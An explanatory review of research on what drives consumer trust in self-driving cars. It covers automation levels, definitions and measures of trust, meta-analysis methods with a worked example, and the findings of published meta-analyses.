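# What drives consumer trust in self-driving cars: the combined evidence of published studies

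## What is trust in a self-driving car, and how are studies of it combined?

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle, does all the driving for at least part of a journey. It steers, brakes and watches the road while the person inside is free to do something else. Waymo, a sister company of Google, already carries the public in robotaxis (driverless taxis that work within a set area) in several American cities. Researchers in psychology, engineering and marketing have run hundreds of surveys, laboratory experiments and test rides to find out why some people trust these vehicles and others do not. They have studied beliefs about safety, familiarity with the technology, the maker's reputation and the respondent's age, among other factors. Their results differ, so several teams have pooled them in meta-analyses, which are statistical averages over many studies. How useful such an average is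 depends on what the researchers meant by trust and how they did the averaging.

### Levels of driving automation

"Self-driving" covers cars that differ greatly in what they require of the person inside. The standard scale, published by the engineering standards body SAE International in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. The examples and roles in the table follow *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023), a review by seven specialists in how people interact with such vehicles.

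| Level | SAE's name | Example | The person's role while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Automatic emergency braking, blind-spot warning | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Adaptive cruise control or lane centring | Drives, with help on speed or steering |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Cruise control and lane centring together | Supervises constantly and remains the driver |
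| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Traffic-jam chauffeur | May stop watching the road, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Local driverless taxi | Passenger, within set areas or conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Taxi that can go wherever a human driver could | Passenger |

The most important division for trust is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human is the driver, even with both hands off the wheel. Most people call Levels 1 and 2 driver assistance, though SAE uses that name only for Level 1, and only a vehicle at Levels 3 to 5 counts as automated. SAE bases the level on the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a car park. If a survey asks about "self-driving cars" without naming a level, respondents may picture anything from a car with good cruise control to a taxi with no steering wheel.

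Level 4 is the highest level of automation that the public can ride in today, and *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars as the example. Where such a service may drive can change. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from every freeway in the state after its robotaxis drove into an active construction closure (Walford, 2026, *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways*).

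### What researchers mean by trust

The most common definition comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automatic systems in aircraft, ships and factories. It treats trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Unlike someone relying on a car in traffic, someone who fills in an online form about a car they may never enter is hardly vulnerable to its mistakes, so their answer is probably closer to a prediction of their own trust than to trust in the full sense.

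Other scholars define trust differently, and Lee and See's main contribution was to organize the competing definitions. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose definition dominates in management research, call trust a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which makes it an intention. Others treat it as a state that a person enters by acting. Lee and See borrowed a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. With a robotaxi, a person might believe that the car brakes for pedestrians (belief), feel able to depend on it (trust, the attitude), say they would take one (intention to use) and then take one (use).

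Each link can fail. A person may trust robotaxis but never ride in one because none operates nearby or the fare is too high. Another may have serious doubts but ride anyway because nothing else is running at two in the morning. Lee and See mention that workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can also affect whether trust in a machine leads to reliance on it.

Acceptance, meaning a favourable attitude to using the vehicles or a willingness to use them, is also distinct from trust. Walker and colleagues warn against stretching the word trust to cover it, though researchers often do. In many of the published meta-analyses, the outcome is willingness to use an automated vehicle, and trust is one of several causes. Perceived usefulness, the belief that the vehicle would bring practical benefits, could affect willingness to use much more than trust, since a person can want the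 benefits and still doubt the machine. In *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, an editorial introducing fifteen new studies, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2024) observed that researchers still do not agree on how to conceptualise or measure trust.

Lee and See also sorted the information that trust rests on into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Most of the factors in the research on cars fit this scheme. Beliefs about safety relate to performance, and explanations from the vehicle relate to process. The manufacturer's reputation relates to purpose, and probably also to performance, because people may take a good name as a sign of good engineering.

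### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Trust also changes with time and place. Walker and colleagues divide it into three layers, following Marsh and Dibben and, later, Hoff and Bashir. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation in general, and it varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust is trust at a particular moment, such as when the car overtakes in rain, and it depends partly on how confident people are in their own driving. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of the system. People form initial learned trust from news reports and friends before they use the system, and dynamic learned trust changes as they use it.

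Two experiments show how experience with a system changes learned trust. In an on-road study that Walker and colleagues summarize, 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) put 59 students in a simulated Level 3 car and asked them every 25 seconds how much they trusted it, from 0 to 10. Trust averaged 8.0 among students whose car warned them of all eight hazards on the route, and 5.6 among those whose car missed four. False alarms barely lowered the average (7.7). The experimenters had told the miss group beforehand that the car might fail to detect obstacles, and the false-alarm group that it might raise false alarms, so these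 instructions may explain part of the gap between the groups.

People who have never ridden in an automated vehicle can report only dispositional and initial learned trust in a survey. A factor that matters at that stage, such as a newspaper headline, may have little effect after twenty rides. Walker and colleagues add that the distinction between situational and learned trust is blurred in practice, and that some researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

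### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See aimed for calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the system can do, rather than for more trust. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities, called overtrust, leads people to misuse it, and too little trust leads them to leave a good system unused. Lee and See gave examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

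*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two collisions from early 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour. Three people in the other vehicles died. The investigators found no record of braking or steering, by driver or system, in the moments before either impact. They concluded that both drivers had relied too heavily on the automation, though one was also impaired by alcohol and speeding through a work zone. Ford had set the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour, because it feared false alarms, and the owner's manual did not state this limit. A driver who had watched the car follow moving traffic smoothly had little chance of learning the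 limit in time, which shows how hard it can be to calibrate trust. The NTSB inferred overreliance from what the drivers did, without measuring their trust, and a distracted or drunk driver may fail to supervise a system without particularly trusting it.

Walker and colleagues argue that the main risk shifts from overtrust to undertrust as automation increases. At Levels 1 and 2 overtrust can kill, because a person must supervise the system. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to take over, so they see the main risk as people avoiding a vehicle that drives well, which is less serious. The safety record lends this some support. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that Waymo's cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The institute also found that the federal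 system for monitoring such vehicles needs improvement. The freeway ban complicates this, because a car can be very good on city streets and poor at construction closures, and well-calibrated trust would have to differ between the two. A passenger cannot correct a robotaxi's mistake, so overtrust at this level would lie in the decision to get in. Even when a study shows that some factor raises trust, whether the rise was deserved remains an open question.

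### How a meta-analysis works

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, divides a review into ten steps in its training slides *Exploring heterogeneity* (2022). Reviewers of trust research follow much the same steps. They first set the question, such as how strongly perceived usefulness is associated with trust, and write down which levels of automation, outcome and kinds of participant a study must cover to be included. They then search databases for every study that might qualify. Thorough reviewers also look for unpublished studies, because studies with weak results are less likely to be published in a journal. Next, they exclude studies that don't meet their criteria and judge how far design flaws may have biased the rest.

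The reviewers extract one effect size from each remaining sample. An effect size is a number that expresses the result on a common scale. Surveys usually yield a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear association. Experiments yield a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. If a team reports four correlations between usefulness and trust from the same 300 people, entering all four would count those people four times, so reviewers average them first or use a model that allows for the overlap.

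Large samples estimate a correlation more precisely than small ones, so most reviewers weight each result by the inverse of its error variance (1/variance). What counts as error depends on the model, and Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues (2010), in *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis*, explain the choice with an imaginary aptitude test. Suppose researchers want the average score of first-year students at one college and test them in five groups. All five groups estimate the same true average, so their results differ only by chance. This is the fixed-effect model. Now suppose the researchers want the average for all colleges in California and test students at five of them. The results vary both by chance and because the colleges' true averages differ. This is the random-effects model, which adds the variance of the true differences, written τ²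 (tau squared), to every study's error variance. This shifts weight from large studies to small ones and increases the uncertainty around the average.

Studies of trust in self-driving cars use different questionnaires, in different countries, about different vehicles, so there is little reason to expect one true correlation behind them all. A random-effects model allows for such variation, but reviewers do not always use one. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, a medical paper, examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used this model and found that 26 of them had potentially moderate or large differences among their studies. Ignoring those differences makes a review's average look more precise than it is.

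### A worked example

Two samples from one study can show how correlations are combined. In *The impact of privacy risk perception on initial trust in autonomous vehicle*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 165 people they classed as professionals and 524 non-professionals to rate how useful automated vehicles are and how much they initially trusted them. The correlation between usefulness and trust was 0.50 among the professionals and 0.61 among the non-professionals.

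Correlations are awkward to average directly, because their sampling error depends on their own size. Reviewers therefore convert each one with a formula known as Fisher's z:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The variance of z is 1/(n − 3), where n is the number of people, so the fixed-effect weight is simply n − 3.

| | Professionals | Non-professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | 0.50 | 0.61 |
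| Fisher's z | 0.5493 | 0.7089 |
| Fixed-effect weight | 162 (24%) | 521 (76%) |
| Random-effects weight | 67 (42%) | 94 (58%) |

The fixed-effect average is (162 × 0.5493 + 521 × 0.7089) / 683 = 0.6711. This converts back to a correlation of about 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.63.

The statistic Q tests whether the two samples differ by more than chance. It is the sum of each sample's weight times its squared distance from the average, here 162 × (0.5493 − 0.6711)² + 521 × (0.7089 − 0.6711)² = 3.15. If the true correlations were equal, Q would on average be the number of samples minus one, here 1. I² is the share of Q above that value, or (3.15 − 1) / 3.15 = 68%.

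Dividing the same excess, 2.15, by a scaling factor that depends on the weights gives an estimate of τ². The factor here is 683 − (162² + 521²)/683 = 247, so the estimate is 0.0087. Each random-effects weight is then 1 / (1/(n − 3) + 0.0087), which produces the last row of the table. The professionals' share of the weight rises from 24% to 42%, which lowers the average towards their lower correlation, to 0.567. The confidence interval widens to between 0.45 and 0.66.

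These two samples only illustrate the steps. Both come from one team using one questionnaire, so they can't show whether the results hold in other countries or with other ways of asking. If the true correlations were identical, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 8 times in 100. Cochrane warns in its teaching material that I² is very uncertain when there are few studies, and here there are only two samples. Even many more samples like these would not show that usefulness creates trust, because people who already trust a machine may well rate it as more useful.

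### How much the studies differ

I² estimates the proportion of the variation between results that is not due to chance, and it depends heavily on sample size. Readers often mistake it for a measure of how widely results vary. If Sun and colleagues had questioned ten times as many people in each group and found the same two correlations, 0.50 and 0.61, I² would have risen from 68% to about 97%, because chance could then explain almost none of the gap. Meta-analyses of large surveys therefore tend to report very high values, and these alone do not show whether the correlations run from 0.55 to 0.60 or from 0.10 to 0.80.

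A prediction interval estimates the range in which the true correlation in a new study is likely to fall. *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity* uses the example of a school class. If the average score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, most students will score between 30 and 70, so that range is a sensible prediction for a student picked at random. In a meta-analysis, studies take the place of students and the standard deviation is τ, which is 0.093 in the worked example. Taken at face value, that puts most true correlations between about 0.43 and 0.68, but a proper interval would be far wider because two samples give such a poor estimate of τ. Adding studies narrows the confidence interval, which covers only the average, but the prediction interval stays wide as long as the true effects differ between studies. The Cochrane handbook's chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*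 (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) recommends prediction intervals for presenting variation between studies, but cautions that the random-effects model assumes the true effects follow a normal distribution.

When results differ a lot, reviewers look for moderators, which are features of the samples or studies that go together with larger or smaller effects. In the example, the only possible moderator is professional background. In a real meta-analysis, it might be the country, the level of automation, the year or the type of study. Reviewers usually compare averages between groups of studies or regress the effect sizes on the feature. These comparisons are weaker than they look because studies are not assigned to countries at random. If every study from one country used the same questionnaire, and no study elsewhere used it, pooling could not separate the effect of the country from that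 of the questionnaire.

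## How do studies measure trust, and do they measure the same thing?

Researchers have no standard way to measure trust. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath and colleagues, 2025), which tests one popular questionnaire, cites a review that counted 30 separate scales for aspects of trust in technology. Other studies record where drivers look, when they take the wheel or how much they sweat. A meta-analysis may combine several of these methods, and its average describes trust only if they all measure roughly the same attitude.

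### The most popular questionnaire

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust in Automated Systems Scale in 2000 to measure trust in automated systems of any kind. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". Researchers reverse the scores for the five distrust statements, then average all 12.

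Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, counted at least 100 reports that had used the survey unaltered, and found that its ratings lean towards the positive end. If this bias raises everyone's score by the same amount, correlations with other factors stay the same. But because of the bias, an average above the midpoint doesn't prove that people trust a machine.

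The scale is popular, but the evidence behind it is limited. Jian and colleagues tested words related to trust, not whole statements, and did not report how they turned the words into statements. Expert reviewers at the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, judged that the original paper met 6 of their 13 criteria. The paper reported no test of reliability (whether the scale gives consistent results) or validity (whether it measures what it should). McGrath and colleagues add that researchers did little to fill this gap over the next 20 years.

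In one sample, answers to the scale's 12 statements agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha measures how consistently a scale's items go together, with a maximum of 1. A high alpha is weak evidence of quality because a scale that repeats the same question will also have one. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), the first four statements (deceptive, underhanded, suspicious, wary) all seem to repeat the same question.

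Researchers also disagree on whether the scale measures one attitude or two. The US Army Research Laboratory (2024) reanalysed older data with a model that splits the statements into two factors. Walker and colleagues suspect such a split may come from the wording, because people tend to answer negative statements differently from positive ones. If distrust is a separate attitude, one average over all 12 statements hides it.

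### What happens when researchers change the wording

Many teams adapt the scale. According to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers how researchers have used and changed it, altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine its validity. A validity test covers only the statements people answered, so once a team rewords or drops statements, the earlier evidence no longer fully applies and the new version needs its own test.

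Some wording changes alter what a trust score measures. *Motivation to interaction media*, a study of new interaction technology for automated vehicles, replaced "the system" with "the interaction mode/virtual image". Its participants rated whether a display was deceptive, and could have trusted the display while doubting the car's driving. A reviewer who relied on the label "automation trust" could easily pool this score with scores for trust in the vehicle.

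Keeping a trust scale's original wording can also cause problems. *Humans vs. Robots*, an experiment on pointing gestures, changed "system" to "arm" after some pilot participants took the stage set to be the system. Walker and colleagues advise researchers to keep the original wording where possible. Replacing "the system" with "the automated vehicle" probably does little harm, since both refer to the thing that drives. Cutting statements is riskier, and McGrath and colleagues offer a tested three-item version for teams that need a short scale.

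### Scales for particular kinds of trust

The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) describes a newer questionnaire, which Körber published in 2019. The questionnaire met 62% of the database's criteria. Some of its 19 statements concern the system itself ("The system works reliably"), while others concern its makers ("The developers are trustworthy") or automation in general ("One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems"). The statements about automation in general measure dispositional trust, so an average over all 19 would mix that with trust in one particular system.

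Measuring situational trust requires asking about a specific moment. Holthausen and colleagues wrote a short scale for automated driving that people complete after a scene, with statements about, for example, whether the car reacted appropriately. Such a scale suits a simulator or a test ride but not a postal survey, because respondents must have seen the scene.

The US Department of Transportation's *Prioritize Reliability and Safety in Design to Foster Situation Trust* (2026) describes a German online survey of 205 people about automated taxis. The researchers divided trust into nine kinds by splitting dispositional, situational and learned trust each into social, data and technical trust. Situational technical trust, which presumably means trust in the taxi's technology in a given situation, had the most influence on respondents' stated willingness to take the risk of using an automated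 taxi.

This result is about how trust affects willingness to use self-driving cars. It suggests that a single trust score can hide which kind of trust matters, but 205 people is a small sample for ranking nine related kinds of trust.

An opinion poll may measure trust with a single question, such as how far the respondent would trust a self-driving car. Walker and colleagues accept single questions only when there is no alternative. With one question, there are no other answers to offset a misreading or a careless reply, and researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions.

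### Ratings during a drive, behaviour and body signals

A questionnaire at the end of a drive doesn't record how trust changed during it. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019) put buttons on a simulator's steering wheel so that 19 students could raise or lower their trust rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, during 16 three-minute drives. Trust averaged 3.51 when the car sounded an alarm for all four hazards on the route and 3.18 when it sounded none.

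The moment-by-moment record also showed people reacting in opposite ways. In 75 drives with a late false alarm, trust fell within ten seconds in 21 and rose in 17. The method was flawed, however, because the software set trust to zero whenever a student drove manually, even though the student might simply have wanted to drive.

Researchers can also measure trust through behaviour instead of relying on what people say. Hu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, reviewed 37 articles and found that drivers with more trust check the automation less often, look longer at other tasks, keep their feet away from the pedals for longer and react more slowly in emergencies. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues in which reported trust was strongly related to how often drivers monitored the car, so ratings and glances probably measure partly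 the same thing.

Behaviour has causes other than trust. A tired driver also looks away and reacts slowly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the available measures, describes paired questions about trust in the machine and confidence in one's own ability, based on the idea that people hand over the task when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Two drivers with equal trust may therefore behave differently because one thinks more highly of their own driving. Behavioural measures also work mainly at Levels 2 and 3, because a robotaxi passenger has no duty to watch the road and no pedals to hover over.

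Researchers also use physiological signals to measure trust. Hu and colleagues report that skin arousal falls as trust rises. In Sheng's simulator, however, the signals and the trust ratings changed under different conditions. Rain changed the students' pupil size and skin response but had no statistically significant effect on their ratings, while the type of alarm changed the ratings but not heart-rate variability. Pupils also widen in dim light, regardless of trust. The study was too small to establish this difference between signals and ratings firmly. Ratings averaged 0.34 lower in rain than in sun, about the same as the gap between all alarms and none.

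*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined several methods. Thirteen drivers sat through three simulated drives, one smooth, one aggressive and one hesitant. They could press a "distrust button" at any time and filled in the Jian scale after each drive. An eye tracker and scalp electrodes recorded their gaze and brain activity.

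In Li and colleagues' study, aggressive driving lowered the trust score, but hesitant driving did not lower it significantly. Both driving styles reduced the power of brain signals at the front of the head. The number of long looks rose from about 115 in the smooth drive to 201 in the hesitant one, while the average look shortened from 600 to 549 milliseconds. Li and colleagues take the rise in long looks as a possible sign of reduced trust. However, the hesitant car made long stops and crept along, so the drive may have lasted longer and given people more time for long looks.

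### Trust scales that contain their own causes

Much of the research tests whether familiarity, perceived safety or the maker's reputation leads to trust, but some trust scales already include questions about these factors.

| Statement in a trust scale | Scale | Factor that studies treat as a cause of trust |
|---|---|---|
| "The system provides security" | Jian | Perceived safety |
| "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome" | Jian | Perceived risk |
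| "I am familiar with the system" | Jian | Familiarity |
| "I already know similar systems" | Körber | Familiarity |
| "The system state was always clear to me" | Körber | Transparency |
| "The developers are trustworthy" | Körber | Reputation |

The Jian scale includes a statement about familiarity, so a study that correlates familiarity with the scale's total score is partly correlating familiarity with itself. Suppose the other 11 statements correlate at 0.6 with one another and not at all with familiarity. The familiarity statement would still correlate at about 0.11 with the total. That is small, but in a four-item scale with the same correlations, it would be about 0.36.

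Short scales seem to be common. In *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, Akyurt (2026) coded 263 trust items from 63 recent studies, about four per study.

The hardest factor to separate from trust is perceived safety, meaning how safe a person believes the vehicle is. Walker and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish the two, yet they define trust in automated driving as a person's evaluation of the vehicle's ability to drive safely. Under these definitions, questionnaires on trust and perceived safety might measure almost the same thing, and a high correlation between them would not show that feeling safe creates trust.

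### A test for overlap

Statisticians have a test for this problem, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT). It compares how strongly the items of two scales correlate across the scales with how strongly they correlate within each scale:

HTMT = average correlation between items of different scales / √(average correlation within scale A × average correlation within scale B)

A value near 1 means that respondents answered the two scales as if they were one. Under a strict rule, the value must be below 0.90 for researchers to say that the scales have discriminant validity, meaning evidence that they measure different things.

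Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, applied the test to survey data from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries, collected by the EU-funded L3Pilot project. Respondents read a description of a Level 3 car and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. The model contains no trust scale. It predicts intention to use the car, mainly from usefulness, social influence, expected enjoyment, ease of use and available support. Five pairs of scales exceeded the test's limit.

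| Pair of scales | HTMT ratio |
|---|---|
| Usefulness and intention to use | 0.966 |
| Social influence and intention to use | 0.950 |
| Ease of use and available support | 0.938 |
| Enjoyment and intention to use | 0.924 |
| Usefulness and enjoyment | 0.924 |

The alphas that Saravanos reports allow a rough estimate of the item correlations behind the top figure. Usefulness items correlated with one another at about 0.68, intention items with one another at about 0.60, and usefulness items with intention items at about 0.62. Respondents' answers to an intention question thus agreed with their answers to a usefulness question about as well as with their answers to another intention question.

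Saravanos points out that every ratio is reliably below 1, so the scales are statistically distinguishable. With more than 18,000 respondents, though, even a trivial difference would pass that test. Saravanos also suggests that people judging an unfamiliar technology may partly be expressing one broad favourable attitude, and that common-method bias (inflated correlation between answers to the same questionnaire) may add to the overlap between scales. The model explains 82.7% of the variation in intention, but that is less impressive if the predictors and the outcome largely measure the same attitude.

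Deleting one usefulness question may have added to the overlap. The question was about doing other activities while the car drives, which is arguably the main thing a Level 3 car offers that driver assistance does not. Saravanos dropped it because it fitted poorly with the other usefulness questions. An earlier analysis of the L3Pilot data had also dropped it. The remaining questions fit together better, but they may be less specific to Level 3 cars.

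### Why overlap makes rankings unreliable

Saravanos's direct coefficients for intention are 0.382 for usefulness, 0.331 for social influence and 0.185 for enjoyment. Each coefficient estimates what one factor adds while the others stay constant. When factors overlap heavily, each adds little beyond the others, and small differences determine which has the largest coefficient.

Suppose two factors correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.80 with intention. Each gets a coefficient of 0.42. If one of the correlations with intention drops from 0.80 to 0.76, the coefficients become 0.61 and 0.21, and one factor looks about three times as important as the other. If the factors correlated at only 0.5 with each other, the same drop would produce coefficients of 0.56 and 0.48.

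Saravanos therefore advises caution about small differences between the coefficients for usefulness, social influence and enjoyment. Nordhoff and colleagues used the same model in an earlier analysis of 9,118 drivers in eight European countries and found that enjoyment was the strongest predictor. European drivers may care more about enjoyment, but overlap between the three factors could be enough to change their order.

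The ranking of factors also depends on which ones the researcher assumes influence the others. In Saravanos's model, social influence affects all the other beliefs. When these indirect effects are included, social influence has a total effect on intention of 0.825, more than twice that of usefulness. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether people find the car useful because their friends approve, or expect their friends to approve because they find it useful. A linear model without this structure predicted the answers slightly better.

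Overlap between scales is a bigger problem for ranking several factors in one model than for a simple correlation between one factor and trust. Even the simple correlation is hard to interpret if the two scales use nearly the same questions.

### What pooling different instruments does to a meta-analysis

Studies can appear to disagree because their scales differ in reliability. Random error in a scale weakens every correlation that involves it. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between usefulness and trust is 0.70 and the usefulness scale has a reliability of 0.90. A team whose trust scale has a reliability of 0.94 would expect to find a correlation of about 0.64, while a team that measures trust with a single question of reliability 0.60 would expect about 0.51. If the first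 team worked in China and the second in Germany, a reviewer might mistake the gap for a cultural difference.

Reviewers can correct for measurement error if studies report how reliable their scales are, though studies that use a single question rarely do. This correction does not help when the scales measure different things. Averaging studies of trust in a display, in a car and in automation generally may give a precise figure that does not match any attitude people hold. Scales also differ in whether they record a judgement or a feeling. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 studies and separated cognitive trust, a reasoned view of how reliable a system is, from affective trust, which rests on emotion. A passenger may believe from crash statistics that a car is safe and still feel afraid in it.

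In *A qualitative systematic review of trust in technology*, Schuetz, Kuai and colleagues (2025) concluded that inconsistent terms and measures make results hard to compare and combine. They identified 62 relationships between trust in technology and its possible causes or consequences, and judged 22 to be well supported. Another 34 had little support. Some of those may be real, but with their evidence split because teams studied them under different names.

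Reviewers could test whether the choice of questionnaire affects results by recording which one each study used and treating it as a moderator. Saravanos notes that earlier meta-analyses of acceptance have found differences by region, automation level, age group, type of ownership and culture, but does not mention differences by questionnaire.

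## Which factors recur in the published meta-analyses?

Some reviewers who pool studies of self-driving cars treat trust as the outcome and look for factors that are associated with it. Others treat acceptance as the outcome, usually a stated intention to use an automated vehicle, and count trust among its possible causes.

### Trust as the outcome

The earliest of these meta-analyses, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), pooled studies of trust in robots rather than self-driving cars. It found an average correlation of 0.26 between trust and the factors studied, and an average standardised difference of 0.71 in experiments. The robot's performance and attributes had the most influence on trust.

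Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation*, extended the work to automation of all kinds. They sorted factors into three categories: human-related (features of the person), automation-related (features of the machine) and environmental (features of the setting). They drew 164 effect sizes from 30 studies that compared groups and 63 from 16 studies that reported correlations. They had too few results on environmental factors to average.

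| Factors | Group comparisons, average g | Correlations, average r |
|---|---|---|
| Human-related | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Automation-related | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| All factors | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. A typical automation-related factor shares about 17% of its variation with trust, and a typical human-related factor about 3%. The group comparisons show almost no difference between the two categories. Their 164 effect sizes come from only 30 studies, so they are weaker evidence than 164 independent results would be.

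Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) asked the same question about AI in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, using 65 articles. Their three categories of factors (the person, the AI and their shared context) all significantly predicted trust. So did many single factors, including how reliable the AI is and how human-like it seems. They also tested whether the results differed between chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Even an equal split would have left about 16 articles on vehicles, which is few for testing many factors.

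Results for AI in general may not hold for cars. For example, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* lists human-likeness as a predictor of trust, but *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?*, a meta-analysis of 66 articles, reports that human-like features in vehicles have an average effect on trust close to zero.

*Trust in AI* (Hancock, 2021), a set of slides for a US National Academies workshop, lists the rules Hancock's team used to choose articles. Each article had to come from a peer-reviewed journal or conference proceedings and include at least one analysis with trust in AI as the outcome. The team excluded children and vulnerable groups such as medical patients, some of whom cannot drive and might benefit greatly from a self-driving car. Hancock called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and warned that the team's model could help someone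 raise trust in a malevolent system.

*Trust in Automated Vehicle: A Meta-Analysis* (2022) focuses on cars and covers more than fifty antecedents of trust, drawing on over 200 publications. Human-related factors were the strongest, the reverse of the order in Schaefer and colleagues' correlations. The difference may be due to what each team counted as a human factor. Testing this requires pooled values for individual factors, and the most detailed set comes from research on acceptance.

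Vongvit, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Trend of Trust Factors in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed the research on trust in self-driving cars without averaging its results. They found fifty factors and ranked them by how often studies had examined them, using Pareto analysis to find the few that account for most of the total. The ranking shows where researchers have looked, but not how strongly each factor is associated with trust.

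### Trust as a cause of acceptance

*What Matters Most* (Wiefel, 2020) was, to its author's knowledge, the first meta-analysis on automated vehicles. The full analysis is a chapter of Wiefel's dissertation, *Mobility in the Advent of Autonomous Driving* (2022). A search of six databases in June 2019 returned 5,138 articles. Screening titles, abstracts and full texts left 67, of which 36 reported usable numbers. Following references in both directions, including to theses and unpublished work, raised the total to 74, and a check of study quality reduced it to 51. One person did all the screening and rating, so there was no way to measure whether a second reader would have chosen the same studies.

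Wiefel included only studies of Levels 3 to 5 with intention to use as the outcome, and excluded studies of how to improve trust. The averages therefore show how closely trust correlates with intention to use, but cannot show what causes trust.

Two adjustments affect the size of the averages. Wiefel corrected each correlation for measurement error, which makes it larger. Wiefel also included studies that reported only regression coefficients, using a formula that turns a coefficient β into an approximate correlation:

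r ≈ 0.98β + 0.05 (without the 0.05 if β is negative)

Converting coefficients into correlations increased the number of publications by a quarter, but the formula is inaccurate when factors overlap. In the earlier example of two heavily overlapping factors, each had a coefficient of 0.42, which the formula converts to a correlation of 0.46, far below the true 0.80. Wiefel acknowledges that the conversions are inexact and, for path coefficients from structural equation models, cites a different method that recovers the correlations through repeated matrix multiplication.

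Wiefel ended up with averages for 30 factors. Six were both statistically significant and above 0.5:

- attitude (0.68)
- perceived usefulness (0.61)
- subjective norms, another name for social influence (0.58)
- efficiency, meaning gains such as saved time (0.53)
- trust (0.52)
- perceived safety (0.51)

The order of these six is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for usefulness (0.48 to 0.71) and safety (0.31 to 0.66) overlap for most of their length. Single studies varied much more. Their correlations between trust and intention ranged from 0.04 to 0.74, so a new study could find a value far from 0.52.

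Some of the averages depend on very little data. The average for environmental benefits is 0.63, the second highest of the 30, but it comes from two correlations and 585 people, and its interval runs from −0.86 to 0.99. The average for efficiency comes from three correlations. Concern for privacy was significant under the fixed-effect model but not under the random-effects model.

Attitude comes first partly because a favourable attitude to using the cars is already a form of acceptance. It is therefore unsurprising that people with a favourable attitude often plan to use them.

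In *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) pooled 36 studies and ranked the factors differently. They started from the technology acceptance model, a standard theory that people adopt a technology because they find it useful and easy to use, and added trust and perceived risk. Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness, perceived risk and ease of use. When they split the results by region, level of automation or age, trust came first in every subgroup.

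Zhang and colleagues used meta-analytic structural equation modelling. In this method, reviewers average the correlations between each pair of factors across studies, then fit a single model of causes and effects to those averages. Different pairs can come from different sets of studies, because few researchers measure every factor. Reviewers must also decide in advance which factors influence which, and that decision can determine which factor ranks first.

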